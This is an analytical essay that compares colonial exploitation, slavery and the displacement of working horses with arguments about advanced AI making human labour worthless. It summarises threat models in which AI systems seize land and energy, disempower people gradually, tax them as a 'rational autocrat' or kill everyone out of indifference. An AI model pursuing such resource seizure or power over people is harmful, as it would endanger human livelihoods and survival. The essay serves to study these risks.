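Spanish settlers on the Caribbean island of Hispaniola depended entirely on the local Taíno people to dig gold and grow food. Under the encomienda system, officials assigned groups of Taíno to individual settlers, who could make them work. Estimates of the island's population in 1492 run from under 100,000 to over a million. The Spanish counted about 60,000 Taíno in 1508 and 26,000 in 1514. Smallpox did not arrive until 1518, so it cannot explain these early losses, although other diseases may have contributed. Overwork, hunger and violence killed a great many. By the 1540s Spanish writers thought only a few hundred Taíno remained.

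The Spanish Crown wanted the Taíno to survive because it took a share of the gold they dug. In 1512 it issued laws to limit their work. But the settlers who controlled their daily lives had less reason to protect them. Many settlers hoped to get rich quickly and go home, and an official could reassign their workers at any time, so they gained little by keeping those workers healthy. They could also replace the Taíno with other people. Slave raiders had nearly emptied the Bahamas by the early 1520s to supply Hispaniola and the pearl fisheries, and ships were bringing in enslaved Africans.

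The Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as his private colony from 1885 to 1908, had a similar problem on a larger scale. Rubber prices were soaring because of the new inflatable tyre, and wild rubber grew in the Congo's forests, but the companies that Leopold licensed needed the inhabitants to gather it. In *Blood Rubber*, Lowes and Montero (2016) describe how the companies used violence and the help of local chiefs to collect the rubber, while people struggled to meet their quotas as the wild supply ran out. *Blood Rubber* also cites historians' estimates that 10 million people, about half the population, died between 1880 and 1920. The figure is very uncertain because no one had counted the population beforehand, and it includes deaths from epidemics.

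The companies obtained their workers as a form of tax, so they paid nothing for them and could turn to another village when one was exhausted. Dell and Olken point out that the Belgians also had a strong incentive to take what they could at once, because growers could in time plant rubber trees elsewhere and bring the price down. In Java, by contrast, the Dutch built 94 sugar factories, as well as roads and railways, that would pay off only if people kept growing cane nearby for many years.

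#### What it costs to lose a worker

Being needed protects workers only to the extent that they are hard or expensive to replace. Hispaniola and the Congo show that this protection also depends on how long the person in control expects to benefit from keeping them alive.

Domar's landlord can illustrate both. In the earlier example, a family forced to work for him grew 80 sacks of grain a year and ate 40, and guarding them took 15, which left him 25. If he could instead drive the family to grow 100 sacks while eating only 25, and guarding still took 15, he would keep 60 sacks a year, but the family would die after two years.

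- If he expects to keep the estate for ten years and cannot replace the family, he does better to keep it alive. He earns 10 × 25 = 250 sacks, against 2 × 60 = 120.
- If he can buy another family every two years, he earns 10 × 60 = 600 sacks, less the price of four replacements. Working families to death then pays whenever a new one costs less than 87.5 sacks.
- If he will lose the estate after four years, it pays even when he cannot replace the family, because he earns 120 sacks instead of 100.

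The second case resembles a sugar island with a regular supply of captives, and the third resembles a company that can sell wild rubber for only a short time. Hispaniola had elements of both. The landlord needs the family's work equally in all three of his cases, so his need alone does not determine whether they live.

The history of American slavery gives this idea some support. Slave ships landed more than two million Africans in the British Caribbean, where fewer than 700,000 people were enslaved when slavery ended in 1834. They landed about 390,000 in what became the United States, where nearly four million people were enslaved by 1860. Some Caribbean planters said openly that buying an adult was cheaper than raising a child. But the price of captives explains only part of the difference. Sugar was deadlier work than tobacco or cotton, and the enslaved population of North America was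 growing through births well before Congress ended imports in 1808. After Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, Caribbean planters took more interest in keeping mothers and infants alive, but on most of the sugar islands deaths continued to exceed births.

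## The view that advanced AI would push people aside

A Caribbean planter who could buy another captive cheaply had less reason to keep his enslaved workers alive. Advanced AI could make replacing a worker much cheaper still, because once developers have trained a system to do a job, its owner can run another copy for the price of the computing power. Many people who write about AI therefore expect human work to lose its value and people to lose their security with it.

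*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, counts seven statements of this argument by six speakers. The speakers reason that AI will match people in most kinds of thinking, that people will then have no necessary role and will only slow things down, and that AI systems able to copy themselves will take over the leading role on Earth. The argument leaves out competition for resources, without which people with no role could still live comfortably.

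### The three steps

A fuller version of the argument has three steps:

1. Advanced AI could do all useful work at least as well as people.
2. People would then cost more to sustain than their work is worth.
3. The land, energy and materials that sustain them would have other uses.

If all three hold, whoever controls these resources, whether AI systems or their human owners, would gain by taking them out of human use. Humanity would then be in the same cell of the four-case table as the Cherokee in the 1830s, when others wanted their land but not their labour.

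The first step is false if there is useful work that AI cannot do, or that customers insist on having a person do. Even a small amount of such work could keep wages high if the rest of the economy depended on it.

The second step also depends on what AI costs to run. In the earlier example, a family grows 100 sacks of grain a year and needs 40 to live on. If a machine can do the same work for the equivalent of 60 sacks a year, the family can charge less than that and still earn the 40 it needs. If the machine costs only 30, nobody will pay the family more than 30, so the family cannot live on its wages.

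The economist Gregory Clark described how engines pushed aside working horses in Britain. The number of working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924. Clark wrote that there was always some wage at which a horse could have kept its job, but that this wage did not cover its feed.

The forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* objects that people are unlikely to be displaced as horses were. It argues that people are imperfect substitutes for AI, so they can specialise, trade with AI systems and become more productive as those systems multiply. One commenter raised the counterargument that comparative advantage may guarantee people work, but not enough pay to buy food.

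Horses also owned nothing, whereas many people own land, houses or shares. If the family owns its field, it can rent it to the machine's owner. The field still yields 100 sacks and the machine costs 30, so the rent can be as high as 70. The family needs only 40, so it goes hungry only if it has no land.

The third step can therefore help people or harm them. If someone could earn the equivalent of 500 sacks a year by covering the field with solar panels, a family with secure rights could charge far more rent, but a family with weak rights would be more likely to lose the field. Gold on their land made the Cherokee less safe, even though the Supreme Court sided with them. The step is false if AI systems and their owners can get all the land and energy they want elsewhere, which Morris thought was possible for energy.

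People who accept some form of this argument disagree about who would take the resources, and how quickly.

### Better trading partners

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that an AI system might gain from trading with people but gain more by getting rid of them. According to Soares, people keep cows partly because they cannot yet turn the parts of a cow into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow meat, the number of cows may collapse. A sufficiently capable AI system could rearrange the matter in human bodies into a better trading partner, and Soares doubts that people are the best partners it could have.

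This version does not need the second step. Even if people's work were worth more than their upkeep, they would be in danger if a replacement were worth still more. In the grain example, the landlord gets 25 sacks a year from a family forced to work the field, but would get 70 from the same field with a machine. He gains by removing the family if doing so costs him less than 45 sacks a year.

No conqueror could turn anyone into something else, but planters in the American South and Spanish settlers on Hispaniola did replace conquered peoples with workers from elsewhere.

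One objection is that AI systems might need property law as much as people do. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast episode, Assadi proposes giving AI systems property rights so that they come to rely on the same system of ownership as people. Killing people or stealing from them would then undermine a system that is extremely valuable to the AI systems. They might also fear that the same could later happen to them.

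American history suggests that property rights might not protect people from advanced AI. Georgia's citizens relied on secure titles to their own farms, yet they took Cherokee land by lottery without putting those titles at risk. A stronger group can keep property rights for its own members and deny them to outsiders. AI systems that understood people very well might not even have to break the law to take their property. They could offer bad bargains, as American treaty officials did around the Great Lakes, or sell addictive products.

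### Extinction through indifference

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, give the most drastic version of this view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think an AI much more capable than people would probably kill everyone, without any ill will.

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), an AI model begins as billions of random numbers, which an automated process adjusts repeatedly until the model gives good answers. Developers choose which behaviour to reward, but not the goals that produce it. Similarly, evolution favoured people who liked sweet food because it contained energy, but their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and contains none. An AI system that learned to please people in training might likewise pursue something far removed from human well-being once it had more power.

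Almost any goal an advanced AI might have would be easier to reach with more power and resources. MIRI's *The Problem* concludes that this puts capable, goal-directed systems in direct conflict with people. The 2025 version on the forum LessWrong argues that human life could not survive in most of the worlds such a system might try to bring about.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, in *Resources for Chapter 5* on the book's website, that AI would have little reason to spare people, because people are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem and AI is unlikely to care about them even a little. Soares adds a motive for killing people that is unrelated to resources: people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and killing them would probably be easier than preparing for whatever they built next.

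Yudkowsky and Soares draw their comparisons mostly from animals. Most people wish orangutans well, but humans still clear the animals' forests because they want the land. The book also contrasts horses with chickens, according to a course page from Bucknell University. People stopped keeping most of their horses once they had better transport, which resembles marginalisation. They still breed chickens because no technology has replaced them, and the chickens live badly, which resembles exploitation.

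The closest human parallel is the spread of farming across Europe, which required no hostility towards foragers. But it took thousands of years, and foragers held out in places such as the Rhine delta. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that advanced AI would leave people no such refuge. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that AI would not even leave people the sunlight that falls on the Earth, less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

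MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90 per cent unless governments act aggressively and soon. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that building superhuman AI any time soon with anything like today's methods would be "a death sentence". But they do not claim certainty. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* compares the book's title to a shout at a friend who is about to drink poison, when nobody would start by mentioning that a doctor might conceivably save him.

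Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objects that the argument proves too much, because it would apply to any descendants changed by training or selection, including human ones. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that human descendants would still share most of our biology, while AI systems would share none. The history of conquest gives this answer little support, because farmers displaced foragers in Europe even though both belonged to the same species. The danger also seems to depend less on alien goals than Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggests, since ordinary human goals and a large difference in power were enough in that case.

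Another objection is that an AI system would need to care about people only slightly to leave them alive. Yudkowsky accepts this in the *Transcript* of a question-and-answer session for the podcast Bankless, but thinks that slight care is as hard to create as complete care. He compares it to programming a computer to run Windows 11 a tiny fraction of the time, which still requires writing all of Windows 11. The comparison assumes that someone must build the care on purpose. Nobody designed people to care about orangutans, yet enough people do to pay for reserves, though not enough to stop the clearing of the orangutans' forests. Training might also leave an AI system with some concern for people by accident, and that concern might be just as weak.

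*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) grants that AI might be selfish, acquisitive and stronger than people, and asks whether it would rob them or trade with them. If people can move between rival AI systems, a system that takes too much drives them away and loses future income. If they can't move, they can threaten to produce only enough to live on, so the system does better by taking only some of what they make. Serfs had a similar hold over their lords. But the threat works only if the AI system wants what people produce. If AI can do all useful work itself, it loses nothing when people stop working, and it still has a reason to take their land.

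### Losing influence without a takeover

Advanced AI could also push people aside slowly, without any AI system turning against them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today largely because these systems cannot run without people. People have some deliberate control through votes, strikes and boycotts. Kulveit and colleagues think the need for human work and thought may matter even more, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

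Their first example is the economy. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of it. People can reliably buy coffee because they have money, and they have money mainly because they can do useful work. If AI does the work instead, firms will start producing for whoever has the money.

States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments funded by oil revenue tend to depend less on their citizens and to be less accountable to them. Even the most destructive ideologies have also needed living followers, which limited the harm they could do. That limit would disappear if AI systems could spread these ideologies instead.

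This could happen even if nobody wants it. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI make decisions more quickly, and a country that relies on human soldiers may fall behind its rivals. When people expect AI to take over a skill, they put less effort into learning it, which makes them easier to replace.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer while AI systems make more of the decisions and control more of the resources. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. AI systems could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or suppliers could stop making things that only people use. Necessities might be scarce and expensive even while entertainment stayed cheap and plentiful.

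They compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America today. These peoples have used modern tools, digital media and closer ties between tribes to make some of their cultures more vibrant than ever, but they have little influence in the states around them. The comparison describes a possible end point but leaves out the wars, epidemics and expulsions that came before it. The history of the Great Lakes fits the argument about dependence better, because Native nations there lost most of their land through a series of treaties once fur traders and Britain no longer needed them.

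One objection is that the economy, the state and culture could keep one another in check. If AI took most jobs, for example, governments could tax its profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would shift the burden onto the state. Citizens would rely on the government's goodwill for their income, while the government would need them less because it depended less on their taxes. Influence between the systems can also work against people, as when tobacco companies used their profits to sway laws and public attitudes. And competition would push firms, states and cultures towards AI at the same time.

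This reply shows how the checks could fail, but not that they would. Aboriginal people in Australia's Northern Territory recovered land after the cattle stations no longer needed their labour, partly by winning the support of other Australians, who still had influence through their votes and work. Humanity as a whole would have no such allies unless some AI systems took its side.

### Farmland for machines

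Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a similar process that is much faster and ends in extinction. In their story, humanoid robots become common from 2027, more and more places grant them legal rights, and in 2030 they join the workforce as legal persons. Robots soon do most of the world's producing and consuming, and people become a minority of voters. In more and more regions, farming pays less than covering the fields with solar panels and other equipment for machines. Food runs short, and most people starve within a few years of the world giving up agriculture.

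Critch and Tsimerman call this unintentional omnicide, meaning that almost everyone dies although nobody set out to kill them. The label does not fit perfectly, because the machines in the story do kill violent protesters, treating them as pests.

The pressure on land in their story resembles what happened when foragers met farmers, who got far more food from the same area, although the story is not based on a historical case. Solar panels commonly turn about a fifth of sunlight into electricity, while most crops store less than 1 per cent of it as food. A machine economy could therefore get far more energy from a field than people can by eating what grows there.

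Scarcity should counter this by raising the price of food until farming is profitable again, but only if the people who need food have money to buy it. During the famine of 1876–78, for example, merchants still exported grain from India. A government could also reserve land for food whatever the market price, so the story depends on people having already lost political power. Critch and Tsimerman present it as a possibility to avoid rather than a forecast.

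### When the owners of AI win

Carvalho assumes that people will keep control of AI, and asks which people will have it. He describes a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome in which a small elite no longer needs anyone else.

In this account, nineteenth- and twentieth-century elites accepted wider voting rights, public schools and healthcare partly because they needed healthy, educated workers and feared strikes and revolts. AI and robots would remove the need for workers, while surveillance would make revolt harder. Carvalho considers even feudalism mild by comparison, because a lord could not grow his own food or manage his estate alone. The lord therefore lived among stewards, clerks, butchers and blacksmiths and had obligations to them.

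Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, pays workers and suppliers, and buys what it wants with the profits, and the government taxes these transactions. With advanced robots, the family could convert the factory to make household servants and farmhands, and live off its own land. It would no longer pay wages or make sales that the government could tax. The family could live as well as before, even as the economy around it shrank.

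Feudal lords in Bohemia and Estonia demanded more forced labour where workers were scarcer, which complicates the contrast between them and owners who needed nobody. Such owners would have less reason to keep people alive, but also less reason to coerce them.

Carvalho names colonised societies as the closest precedent, mainly to make a point about lost skills. Colonial governments took land and children and attacked rituals, hunting and fishing, and political institutions. Many communities lost the role models and knowledge they needed to keep up their old way of life, and their members struggled to join the new economy.

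Carvalho thinks AI could set off a similar decline. A student who hears that an AI system codes better than 85 per cent of competitors may decide not to learn to code. The next generation of programmers is then weaker, so the same system outperforms more of them, and firms replace more people. The parallel is incomplete because colonial governments used force, while the student makes a choice. But that choice may be sensible for one person and still do damage when millions make it.

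Carvalho questions the common expectation that democratic governments would prevent the worst by paying a basic income. The elite would have no material reason to support one, Carvalho argues, and families producing for themselves would leave little to tax. Moral commitment might not be enough either, because owners who rarely met non-owners could lose the sense of belonging to the same society.

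Cheap AI is a more serious problem for this version. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched the best American ones at much lower cost. If small organisations and individuals could run advanced AI themselves, a few companies could not control everyone else's access to it. Carvalho concedes that this would weaken those companies, but expects large firms selling services built on AI to gain power instead. Governments might also restrict the most capable systems for security reasons. Even if AI were cheap, the elite would no longer need other people's work.

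But it would also end other people's need for the elite's wages. A household with its own robots could grow its food and build its house without an employer if it had land, energy and materials. If only a few families owned those, everyone else would have plenty of labour but nothing to use it on.

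## The view that advanced AI would keep people as workers or trading partners

People who own nothing but their labour can live by selling it if somebody wants to buy it. Some economists and AI researchers think there would be buyers even if AI were better than people at every task.

### Trade with ants

Sceptics often answer that people do not trade with ants, meaning that ants are so weak and have so little to offer that people can ignore their interests. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this is mostly wrong about ants. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue into cracks, check walls for smoke and chase pests off crops. People cannot force ants to do this work, and killing them yields only some soil and a few crumbs.

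Grace estimates the cost of hiring an ant colony to clean a small cafeteria. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food, or about $3 worth of sugar. She allows $5 to cover more than bare upkeep. If a colony of meat ants strips a 1.5-kilogram carcass in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day, and the crumbs on the cafeteria floor probably weigh less than 50 grams. The colony could therefore clean the cafeteria for about $5 a day, which would pay a human cleaner at $35 an hour for less than nine minutes. These are rough guesses, and they are inconsistent because a colony that eats 2 kilograms a day must be able to carry far more than 70 grams. Correcting this would make ants look like better value.

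Grace argues that people do not hire ants because they cannot tell ants what to do or promise to pay them. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a bargain they made five minutes ago. If people could make ants even a simple offer, such as a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen, both sides would gain. AI systems can already talk to people, so an inability to communicate would not prevent trade between them.

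Grace concedes that people might eventually be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people, because ants can do things that people cannot, while AI may eventually do everything that people can. She expects niche uses for people to last for a while, since AI might become very powerful before it can do every human job. She also points out that even an unskilled creature can be useful by moving out of the way when asked. But that offers little security, since Native nations around the Great Lakes were useful to American settlers in the same way when they signed treaties and moved west.

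### Comparative advantage

Another argument for trade rests on comparative advantage and does not require people to be better than AI at anything. The economist David Ricardo used comparative advantage two centuries ago to explain trade between countries. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an essay by the economics writer Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, applies the idea to AI. The numbers below are adapted from its example about doctors and engineers.

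| | Consultations per hour | Engineering drawings per hour | Drawings given up per consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI system** | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| **Doctor** | 2 | 1 | ½ |

Suppose there is one AI system and one doctor, and patients need two consultations an hour. The AI system is better at both jobs, but the doctor gives up less of the other work to see a patient.

- If the AI system sees the patients, it spends 12 minutes on them and finishes 16 drawings in the rest of the hour. The doctor finishes 1 drawing, which makes 17.
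- If the doctor sees the patients, the AI system can draw for the whole hour and finishes 20.

If each drawing sells for $100, this division of work produces an extra $300 an hour. The system's owner gains if the doctor's hourly wage is less than $400, the value of the four drawings the system would otherwise not make. The doctor gains if it is more than $100, the value of the one drawing the doctor could make instead.

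The result depends on AI time being scarce. If the owner could start a second system at no cost, the second would see the patients while the first drew. Noahpinion argues that computing power will always be limited, which constrains AI but not people, whose brains don't use it. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* likewise argues that people stay useful because they are short of time, whereas AI is short of computing power.

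### The ceiling on wages

Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but it does not determine wages or the number of jobs, as *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out. The doctor, like the family whose field a machine could work, can charge no more than AI would cost for the same job, unless patients insist on seeing a person.

In the example, AI time is worth $2,000 an hour, so 12 minutes of it costs $400. Suppose firms can build as many AI systems as they like and run them for $50 an hour, with all costs included. Competition then lowers the price of AI time to $50 an hour and the price of a drawing to $2.50. The two consultations the doctor does in an hour now cost $10 from an AI, so the doctor can earn at most $10 an hour. The doctor still has a comparative advantage in consultations, and still gains from trade, because drawing would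 bring in only $2.50 an hour. But if food, housing and other necessities cost $15 for every hour worked, the doctor cannot live on the wage.

The general rule is

w ≤ r ÷ k

where w is the person's hourly wage and r is the price of an hour of AI time. The last term, k, is how many times more work the AI system does in an hour than the person does, measured in the job where the person comes closest. In the example, k is 5, so the doctor can live on the wage only if AI time costs at least $75 an hour. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, finds a similar limit in a model of the whole economy, where wages end up at the value of the computing power that could replace the worker.

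In the past, wages could not stay below what people needed to live, because workers would starve, labour would become scarcer and wages would rise again. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) argues that this would no longer hold if AI could replace every worker, because wages could then fall to whatever it costs to keep an AI system running. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. People would not necessarily starve, since they might also live on investments, welfare or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off even as wages collapse.

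### What happened to working horses

Working horses went through something similar, although new machines at first created more work for them. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how English canals let a horse pull about 50 times as much as it could on a road, and people responded by shipping far more goods. Railways then replaced most long-distance coaches. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

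Engines that could do nearly all of a horse's work ended this growth. Olmstead and Rhode report in *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001) that American farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918 and fewer than 3 million in 1960. As late as 1940, more than half of farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, and fewer than one in twenty had only tractors.

Horses had a comparative advantage even while tractors were replacing them. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives an example in which a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (one ton over five miles), while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plough an acre, the horse therefore gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up 10. A farmer who has both should let the horse plough an acre, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if that extra haulage earns less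 than the horse's upkeep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

Cheaper food did not save the horses. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but the post's author suggests in the comments that the other costs of keeping a horse were the problem, because tractors did not make stables, vets or the farmer's time any cheaper. People could be in the same position if AI made food and manufactured goods cheap but left rents high.

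The land that fed horses also had a better use. According to Olmstead and Rhode, a mature farm horse needed about three acres of cropland a year. Feeding horses and mules, including those in cities and mines, took 93 million acres of American cropland in 1915 and 5 million in 1960. Farmers used the freed land to grow food and fibre for people.

Most horses did not end up at the glue factory when machines replaced them, although writers on AI often say they did. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered only 19,000, or 6 per cent. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor, so the decline must have come largely from breeding fewer replacements. By 1999 the United States had about 5.3 million horses and similar animals, almost all of them for recreation. Most of the work that remains for horses, such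 as racing and pony rides, is work that only a horse can do.

### Why people might do better than horses

*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) gives three reasons why people are unlikely to be replaced as horses were. One is that engines were about equally superior at everything horses did, while AI's lead over people varies from task to task, so people can specialise where the lead is smallest. This helps, but it may not be enough. In the example above, the AI system is 5 times as productive as the doctor at one job and 20 times as productive at the other, and the doctor's wage still falls to $10. Tabarrok accepts that the prices of what people make could fall faster than their output rises.

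His next reason is that people can use new technology, whereas a horse cannot drive a tractor. In this example, though, new tools raise the ceiling on the doctor's wage only if they help the doctor more than they help the AI system. Suppose better instruments let the doctor hold four consultations an hour while the AI system still holds ten. The ceiling then rises from $10 to $20, which is enough to live on. If the instruments also let the AI system work twice as fast, the ceiling stays at $10.

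Tabarrok also expects people to own the AI systems and to spend much of the profit on one another's services, whereas horses had no control over what their owners bought. The ceiling does not apply to work that customers want a person to do, such as waiting at tables or making things by hand. Such work could support many people if AI has many owners who spend freely, but far fewer if it has only a few owners. Tabarrok worries most about fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence, which would replace many workers without making society much richer.

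Noahpinion relies more on scarcity. A richer society will find valuable new uses for computing power however much there is, so AI time need not become cheap. The cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years, which suggests computing power will stay hard to expand. But the ceiling on wages depends on the price of one more hour of AI time, not on how much AI produces in total. If firms keep building systems until the best remaining use is worth $50 an hour, the doctor will earn at most $10 an hour, even in a very rich society.

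Noahpinion also makes an exception for energy, which both people and AI need. If energy rather than chips limits AI, the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until other people cannot afford food. When Noah Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he said that many readers had taken it as a promise of good jobs, when he had only argued that such jobs were possible. He also called for laws to stop data centres from using too much of the land and energy that people need. This protection depends on people having enough political power to pass and enforce those laws.

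### When taking pays better than trading

Ricardo's theory also assumes that either side can refuse to trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that trade makes both countries better off than they would be on their own, but this matters only if each could choose to be on its own. If England had conquered Portugal, England's ruler would still have wanted the Portuguese to make whatever they were relatively best at. But the ruler could have kept the gains, because the Portuguese, like horses, could not have chosen to be left alone.

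*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues that comparative advantage does not imply that Europeans would have done best by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, since the land might have been worth more than anything its owners could make. Around the Great Lakes, for example, both sides gained from the fur trade, but Native nations still lost their land.

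Trade must also be worth more than it costs to arrange. A reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* compares people to a toddler who offers to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. Most parents would refuse, even if the toddler worked for free. Similarly, if briefing the doctor, checking the results and waiting for them costs the AI system's owner $12 an hour, hiring the doctor for work worth $10 an hour loses money even if the doctor works for free. Horses faced a similar problem when people rebuilt towns around cars, because noisy roads and a lack of hitching posts made horses harder to use.

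### The costs of conflict

Even a much stronger side may prefer a bargain to a fight. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects AI systems with goals of their own to seek legal rights, get jobs and trade their labour for property, because they could achieve a great deal that way. In a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he adds that war usually costs more than trade, whatever the two sides want. Economists generally assume that people have different goals, but do not conclude from this that they will fight.

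Economists explain wars by failures of bargaining, and *Will AI and humanity go to war?* argues that two kinds of failure are especially likely between people and AI. People may misjudge the strength of AI systems, which is hard to measure, and the two sides may be unable to commit to a deal. A side that is growing stronger has a reason to accept terms now and break them later, as the United States did with the Treaty of Greenville.

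The weaker side could also bargain successfully and still get too little to live on. In the earlier example, removing a family from its field by force cost the equivalent of 15 sacks of grain a year, so the stronger side would pay the family up to 15 sacks to leave quietly. Both sides prefer this to a fight, but the family needs 40 sacks to live.

Some defenders find further grounds for optimism in nature, where species with conflicting interests usually settle into one of three relationships:

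- **Mutualism**, in which both gain. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves leave the young monkeys alone and catch rodents more easily.
- **Avoidance**, in which conflict costs more than it is worth. Swimmers keep away from jellyfish, and nobody tries to exterminate them.
- **Indifference**, in which the stronger species barely notices the weaker one. This is how most people relate to plankton.

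Extermination is rare by comparison. Greater intelligence would make killing easier, but it would also make cooperating or keeping out of the way easier, so defenders of this view see no reason to expect worse from AI.

However, most pairs of species hardly compete, so the overall rate of extermination understates the rate among pairs that do. Orangutans, which live on land that people want, have fared much worse than plankton. Humanity uses a large share of the Earth's best land, so an AI system that had a use for land might compete with people for it.

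### Trade or exploitation

Being useful to AI could mean anything from a comfortable living to forced labour, and we can't tell which from pay alone. Offered the same $10 wage, a doctor who owns a house and shares can turn the job down and will take it only if it makes life better, while a doctor who owns nothing must take it or go hungry. If the owners of AI also keep everyone else from getting land and computing power, and profit from the resulting cheap labour, the arrangement is exploitation in Wright's sense, even though the doctor signs a contract.

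AI systems could exploit people directly, without human owners. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, an AI system that people can neither punish nor escape becomes a "rational autocrat", which taxes them instead of taking everything. Let S be what it gets this year by seizing everything, s what it can seize in each later year, when people have little reason to produce more, and T the yearly tax. The system prefers to tax if

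δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ is the value it places on next year's income compared with this year's. Suppose that seizure brings in 100 units now and 20 a year afterwards, while taxation brings in 60 every year. The system then taxes people if δ is at least 0.5, meaning that it values next year's income at least half as much as this year's. The paper expects AI systems to be patient because they have no natural lifespan. It therefore warns against deliberately building short-sighted AI, which some safety researchers favour because it might be less inclined to seek power. Spanish settlers on Hispaniola are an example of what short-sighted rulers can do.

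The result changes if machines can use the seized land and equipment to produce 70 units a year. The left-hand side of the formula is then at most 30 and the right-hand side is still 40, so even a perfectly patient system takes everything.

Human owners could use AI to make forced labour cheaper. Domar's landlord spent 55 sacks of grain a year on a family of forced labourers who grew 80, and 15 of the 55 went on guarding them. If AI surveillance cut the cost of guarding to 2 sacks, the family would cost him only 42. If a machine could grow the same 80 sacks for 50, he would choose it over a family watched by human guards, but he would keep a family watched by AI unless free workers would do the job for less than 42. Once the machine cost only 30, he would have no use for the family. Exploitation is therefore most likely while AI is good enough to control people but too expensive to replace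 them.

### Would exploitation be safer than being unwanted?

Wright's argument from dependence implies that advanced AI would keep people as workers or trading partners. But dependence protects workers only to the extent that they are expensive to replace, as on the Caribbean sugar islands. If AI systems or their owners could replace a worker with a slightly more expensive machine, they would lose very little when the worker died.

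*Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering* argues that people would suffer more if a superintelligent AI hostile to human interests exploited them than if it had no use for them. It assumes that such an AI has already won or will win. A system only slightly more capable than people would have to fight a long war, and might then need them as workers or to predict how other people behave. The post compares this with the way people use animals, and argues that most of the suffering would come from being used. A far more capable system could win quickly and would not need people for these purposes.

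Wright's argument is about survival and this one is about suffering, so both could be right. People who survive have a chance to recover. The people of Java outlasted Dutch rule, whereas the foragers of Britain left few or no descendants. But an AI ruler with no natural lifespan might be much harder to outlast than a colonial government. Exploited people who demand better terms also give their masters a reason to replace them, as happened to Aboriginal stockmen in northern Australia after they won equal pay.

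## The view that AI is not like an arriving civilisation

The hopes and fears described so far both treat advanced AI as a newcomer with needs of its own. There are several objections to this picture, and their force depends on how a writer uses the history. Some writers use it to forecast that people will probably fare badly, because weaker societies usually did. Others take only a mechanism from it: the stronger side's treatment of the weaker depends on what the stronger side needs and the drawbacks of each option. An objection can undermine the forecast without refuting the mechanism.

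### People build AI and can choose its goals

Unlike the Cherokee, who had no say in what Georgia's farmers wanted, AI developers have a say in what their systems pursue. If they could build AI that wanted people to do well, or that wanted nothing for itself, they could make the newcomer harmless before it arrived.

AI developers already publish their aims for their models. In October 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists the five values around which the document is organised: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness comes first, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as understanding what matters to people and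 helping them pursue it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the model must also support attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down. He contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the rival company Anthropic uses to train its Claude models.

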